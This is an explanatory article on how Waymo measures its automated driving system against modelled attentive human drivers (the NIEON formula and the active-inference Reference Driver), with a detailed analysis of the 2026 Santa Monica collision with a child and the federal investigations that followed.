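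*Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) measures response time from the first evidence that contradicts what the driver expected. In this example, that is when the other car is moving too fast to stop comfortably at the junction. The researchers work for Waymo, and Johan Engström also led the earlier work that defined inattention as a mismatch. Their model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict".

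They also mark the moment when the evidence has become unmistakable. The time between the two moments is the ramp-up time, and the response time depends on it:

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time (in seconds)

The modeled driver therefore responds to a sudden surprise after about 0.6 seconds, and to one that unfolds over two seconds after about 1.6 seconds. When a car ahead brakes, timing usually starts when its brake lights come on, unless the driver would have expected them, as at a red light. The ramp-up ends when that car's image is growing by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) per second, a threshold the researchers call somewhat arbitrary.

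In the navigation-screen example, if the car ahead is 1.8 metres wide, its image reaches the threshold about 1.1 seconds after it starts to brake. The formula then gives an attentive follower a response time of about 1.1 seconds instead of the 1.0 second assumed earlier, so the follower stops about 5 metres behind the car ahead instead of 7. If the car ahead braked at 3 m/s² instead of 7, the response would take about 1.6 seconds.

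Engström and colleagues fitted the formula to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from the larger American recording project. They left out drivers who looked away or showed signs of impairment. As in the 100-Car study, some drivers who seemed attentive were probably daydreaming, so a fully attentive driver might respond a little faster than NIEON.

They then compared the formula's predictions with the average response times in four simulator experiments in which a car ahead braked unexpectedly:

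| Gap | Braking of the car ahead | Ramp-up time | Predicted response | Observed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 s | 5.9 m/s² | 0.7 s | 0.94 s | 1.04 s |
| 1.5 s | 5.0 m/s² | 2.6 s | 1.87 s | 2.18 s |
| 1.5 s | 3.4 m/s² | 2.9 s | 2.02 s | 1.82 s |
| 2.5 s | 5.4 m/s² | 3.6 s | 2.36 s | 3.16 s |

The model's predictions are far more accurate than a fixed response time of 1.25 seconds, a standard figure for brake lights. But they were compared with only four averages, and in the slowest case the predicted response was 0.8 seconds too fast. In three of the experiments, the surprise also unfolded more slowly than in any of the 36 real events.

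### How Waymo uses the model

Waymo uses the NIEON reference driver to help decide whether new software is ready for the road. It simulates situations in which another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light, and compares its software with NIEON.

The reference driver, NIEON, has an advantage over real people. Waymo simulates it braking, swerving left and swerving right, then counts only the best result. A person would have to choose without knowing the outcomes. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that NIEON's performance "does not exist in the current human driving population", since every driver looks away from the road at times.

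The software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model within each group of similar situations, but it doesn't have to beat the model in every simulation. A collision with a pedestrian counts as a serious-injury event if the predicted chance of serious injury is at least 1.5% for a child or 10% for an adult.

Waymo can make the test harder by reducing the constant in the formula, which is 0.63 in the published version. This is rather like comparing the software with quicker drivers. Waymo uses a quicker driver for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. That is sensible because pedestrians and cyclists have no car body to protect them, but it also means that Waymo sets the difficulty of its own test.

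### Sixteen reconstructed conflicts

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), who work for Waymo, simulated the company's automated system and a model of an attentive driver in reconstructions of real fatal crashes. The crashes had happened over ten years in the part of Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operated. The researchers put Waymo's system in the position of the driver who had to respond to someone else's sudden action, and left out cases in which another vehicle would have hit it from behind.

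Waymo's system entered 16 conflicts and avoided a collision in 12 of them (75%). The NIEON model avoided a collision in 10 (62.5%), made the collision less severe in five, and did neither in the remaining one. Waymo's system reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and NIEON reduced it by 84%, so the remaining risk was less than half as high with Waymo's system (7% compared with 16%).

The system avoided only two more collisions than the model, which is too few to show how much better the system is in general. The injury results are more persuasive, because the system's injury risk was lower than the model's in all 16 conflicts. But Kusano and colleagues had already cited the model's 84% in 2022, so the simulated software is probably several years old.

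NIEON, the simulated human driver, takes over only once a conflict has begun. Until then, the simulation uses the automated car's behaviour, including its speed and lane position. Scanlon and colleagues did this to separate how well each driver responds to a conflict from how well each avoids getting into one.

It also limits what the result can show. The reference driver starts at the same speed as Waymo's car, whether that car slowed down because a parked van blocked its view or drove past the van too fast. An automated car with very quick brakes could therefore beat NIEON in every conflict while getting into conflicts that a careful person would have avoided.

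### The Reference Driver

In June 2026, Waymo announced the Reference Driver, a model it developed with Delft University of Technology. The research appeared in Nature Communications as *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). While NIEON's formula gives only the response time, the new model also simulates how a driver chooses between braking and steering and can change plans as events unfold.

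It applies active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which living things act so as to keep finding what they expect and prefer. A driver expects and prefers to make progress without hitting anything. The simulation repeats these steps many times during a conflict:

1. The simulated driver estimates the other vehicle's distance and speed from the size of its image and how fast that image is growing. Very slow growth goes unnoticed.
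2. The program generates many paths that the other vehicle might take. It favours paths that obey traffic rules, but less so once the vehicle has broken one.
3. It scores the driver's current plan against these paths. A plan scores badly if it is likely to end in a collision, and also if it involves harsh braking, leaving the lane or losing speed.
4. Bad scores accumulate. Only when the total reaches a threshold does the driver look for a new plan.
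5. The driver picks the best of a limited number of new plans. Moving a foot from the accelerator to the brake takes another 0.2 seconds.

In one simulation, the driver follows 1.5 seconds behind another car at 54 km/h, much as in the navigation-screen example, and the car ahead brakes hard. The simulated driver takes 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to accumulate enough evidence and 0.2 to move the foot, for a total of 1.4 seconds. With that response time, the following car in the navigation-screen example would avoid a collision by only 1.4 metres. Over many runs with gaps of 1.5 seconds or less, the response time was typically closer to one second.

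Schumann and colleagues checked the model against three sets of human data. They adjusted its settings by hand to match the first two, one from earlier research on drivers following a braking car and the other from a simulator experiment in Leeds. They then tested it, without further adjustment, on a Canadian simulator experiment in which a car turned right into the participant's path. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the participants'. This result is the best evidence that the model can be applied to new situations, but it covers only two versions of one manoeuvre, with 26 people's responses to each.

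The Leeds experiment illustrates what a realistic human standard involves. An oncoming car veered towards the participant's lane at a steep, medium or shallow angle. At the steep and shallow angles, most people steered around it. At the medium angle, the car came straight at them with no obvious way to avoid it, and most of them crashed. The model crashed in 82% of its runs at that angle. When the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 52%.

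An automated car could therefore crash in most such encounters and still do as well as the Reference Driver. NIEON would probably be a harder standard here, because Waymo looks at how each of the model's three manoeuvres turns out and counts only the best one. Which model is fairer depends on whether the public should expect an automated car to match a good human driver or to do what is physically possible.

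The Reference Driver could also cover the period before a conflict begins, which NIEON does not model. Waymo says it can model how a competent driver anticipates risks and avoids conflicts altogether. This claim has some basis because the program also scores plans higher if they would reduce the driver's uncertainty, such as moving to get a better view. An earlier version simulated driving past objects that block the view.

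But in all three comparisons with human data, drivers were responding to another vehicle that had already started a conflict. Removing the credit for reducing uncertainty made almost no difference in those tests. Schumann and colleagues write that the model still needs work on road users hidden behind objects. It also sets no limit on how well the driver can detect sideways movement, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Its ability to anticipate a child running out from between stopped cars is therefore largely untested, at least in the published comparisons.

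Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so other researchers can run such tests themselves.

### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

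According to Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before hitting her. The company said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). The Robot Report noted that this was hard to verify because Waymo had not released video. The model was presumably NIEON, since Waymo did not announce the Reference Driver until June.

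The difference between 6 and 14 mph corresponds to about 0.3 seconds of response time in an illustrative calculation, which is not a reconstruction of the crash. The calculation assumes that both drivers brake from 17 mph at a constant 7.5 m/s² and reach the girl at the same point. Slowing to 6 mph takes 3.4 metres and slowing to 14 mph takes 1.2 metres, so the automated car began braking about 2.1 metres earlier. At 17 mph (7.6 m/s), a car covers that distance in about 0.3 seconds.

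That is an advantage, because a child hit at 6 mph is much less likely to be seriously injured than one hit at 14 mph. But if the model was NIEON, the simulated human also approached at 17 mph, because NIEON inherits the automated car's speed. In that case, the 14 mph figure doesn't show how fast a careful person would have been driving past a queue of cars outside a school.

To see how much the approach speed matters, suppose the human needs 1.0 second to respond. For that driver to hit the girl at 14 mph, she must have come into view about 8.8 metres ahead (7.6 metres covered before braking and 1.2 metres while braking). From the same distance, other approach speeds give these results:

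| Driver | Approach speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive human | 17 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| Attentive human | 15 mph | Hits her at about 8 mph |
| Attentive human | 12 mph | Stops about 1.6 m short |
| Automated car | 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph |
| Automated car | 15 mph | Stops about 1 m short |

A human approaching at 12 mph would have done better than the automated car did at 17 mph, despite responding more slowly. The driver at 12 mph stops in time with any response time longer than about 0.3 seconds, not only with one of exactly 1.0 second.

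The last row shows that the automated car would also have avoided the collision at 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left. The distance needed to slow from one speed to another is proportional to the difference between their squares. The car had enough room to slow from 17 to 6 mph, which takes a distance proportional to 17² − 6² = 253. Stopping from 15 mph takes less, because 15² = 225. This holds for any braking rate, as long as it is the same in both cases. By the counterfactual test, the extra 2 mph was therefore a cause of the collision, although the car was well below the legal limit.

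These calculations assume that the girl comes into view at the same distance whatever the car's speed. But a slower car would have reached that spot later, when she might already have crossed.

Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many human drivers, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed (*Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*). This is a good reason to think the car did better than many ordinary drivers would have. But a careful driver, which is a stricter standard, might have expected children to get out of cars near a school at 8:30 in the morning.

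### What federal investigators are asking

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 28 January to establish whether the car exercised appropriate caution before the child appeared, given that it was near a school at drop-off time, Autonomous Vehicle International reports. The agency also plans to review how the car behaved in the school zone and responded after the impact, according to Ramesh in The American Bazaar.

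NHTSA's opening document mentions a crossing guard, other children and several double-parked vehicles nearby. An attentive driver could have seen all of these before the girl stepped out. NIEON's response time would be the same if they had been absent, because it is measured only from the moment of surprise.

NHTSA wrote that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB, using video from the school and the car, places that SUV in the queue at the stop sign. The difference could affect what a careful driver should have expected, since drivers often pass queues at stop signs without a child running out.

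The NTSB is investigating separately to determine the probable cause and recommend ways to prevent similar crashes. Its account was still marked preliminary in September 2026, and neither agency appears to have published a conclusion.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry into how Waymo's cars behave around schoolchildren, a recall query covering 2,895 cars over school bus safety violations, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A car can illegally pass a stopped school bus without coming close to hitting anyone, so a test that compares only collisions and injuries would not count the violation as a failure.
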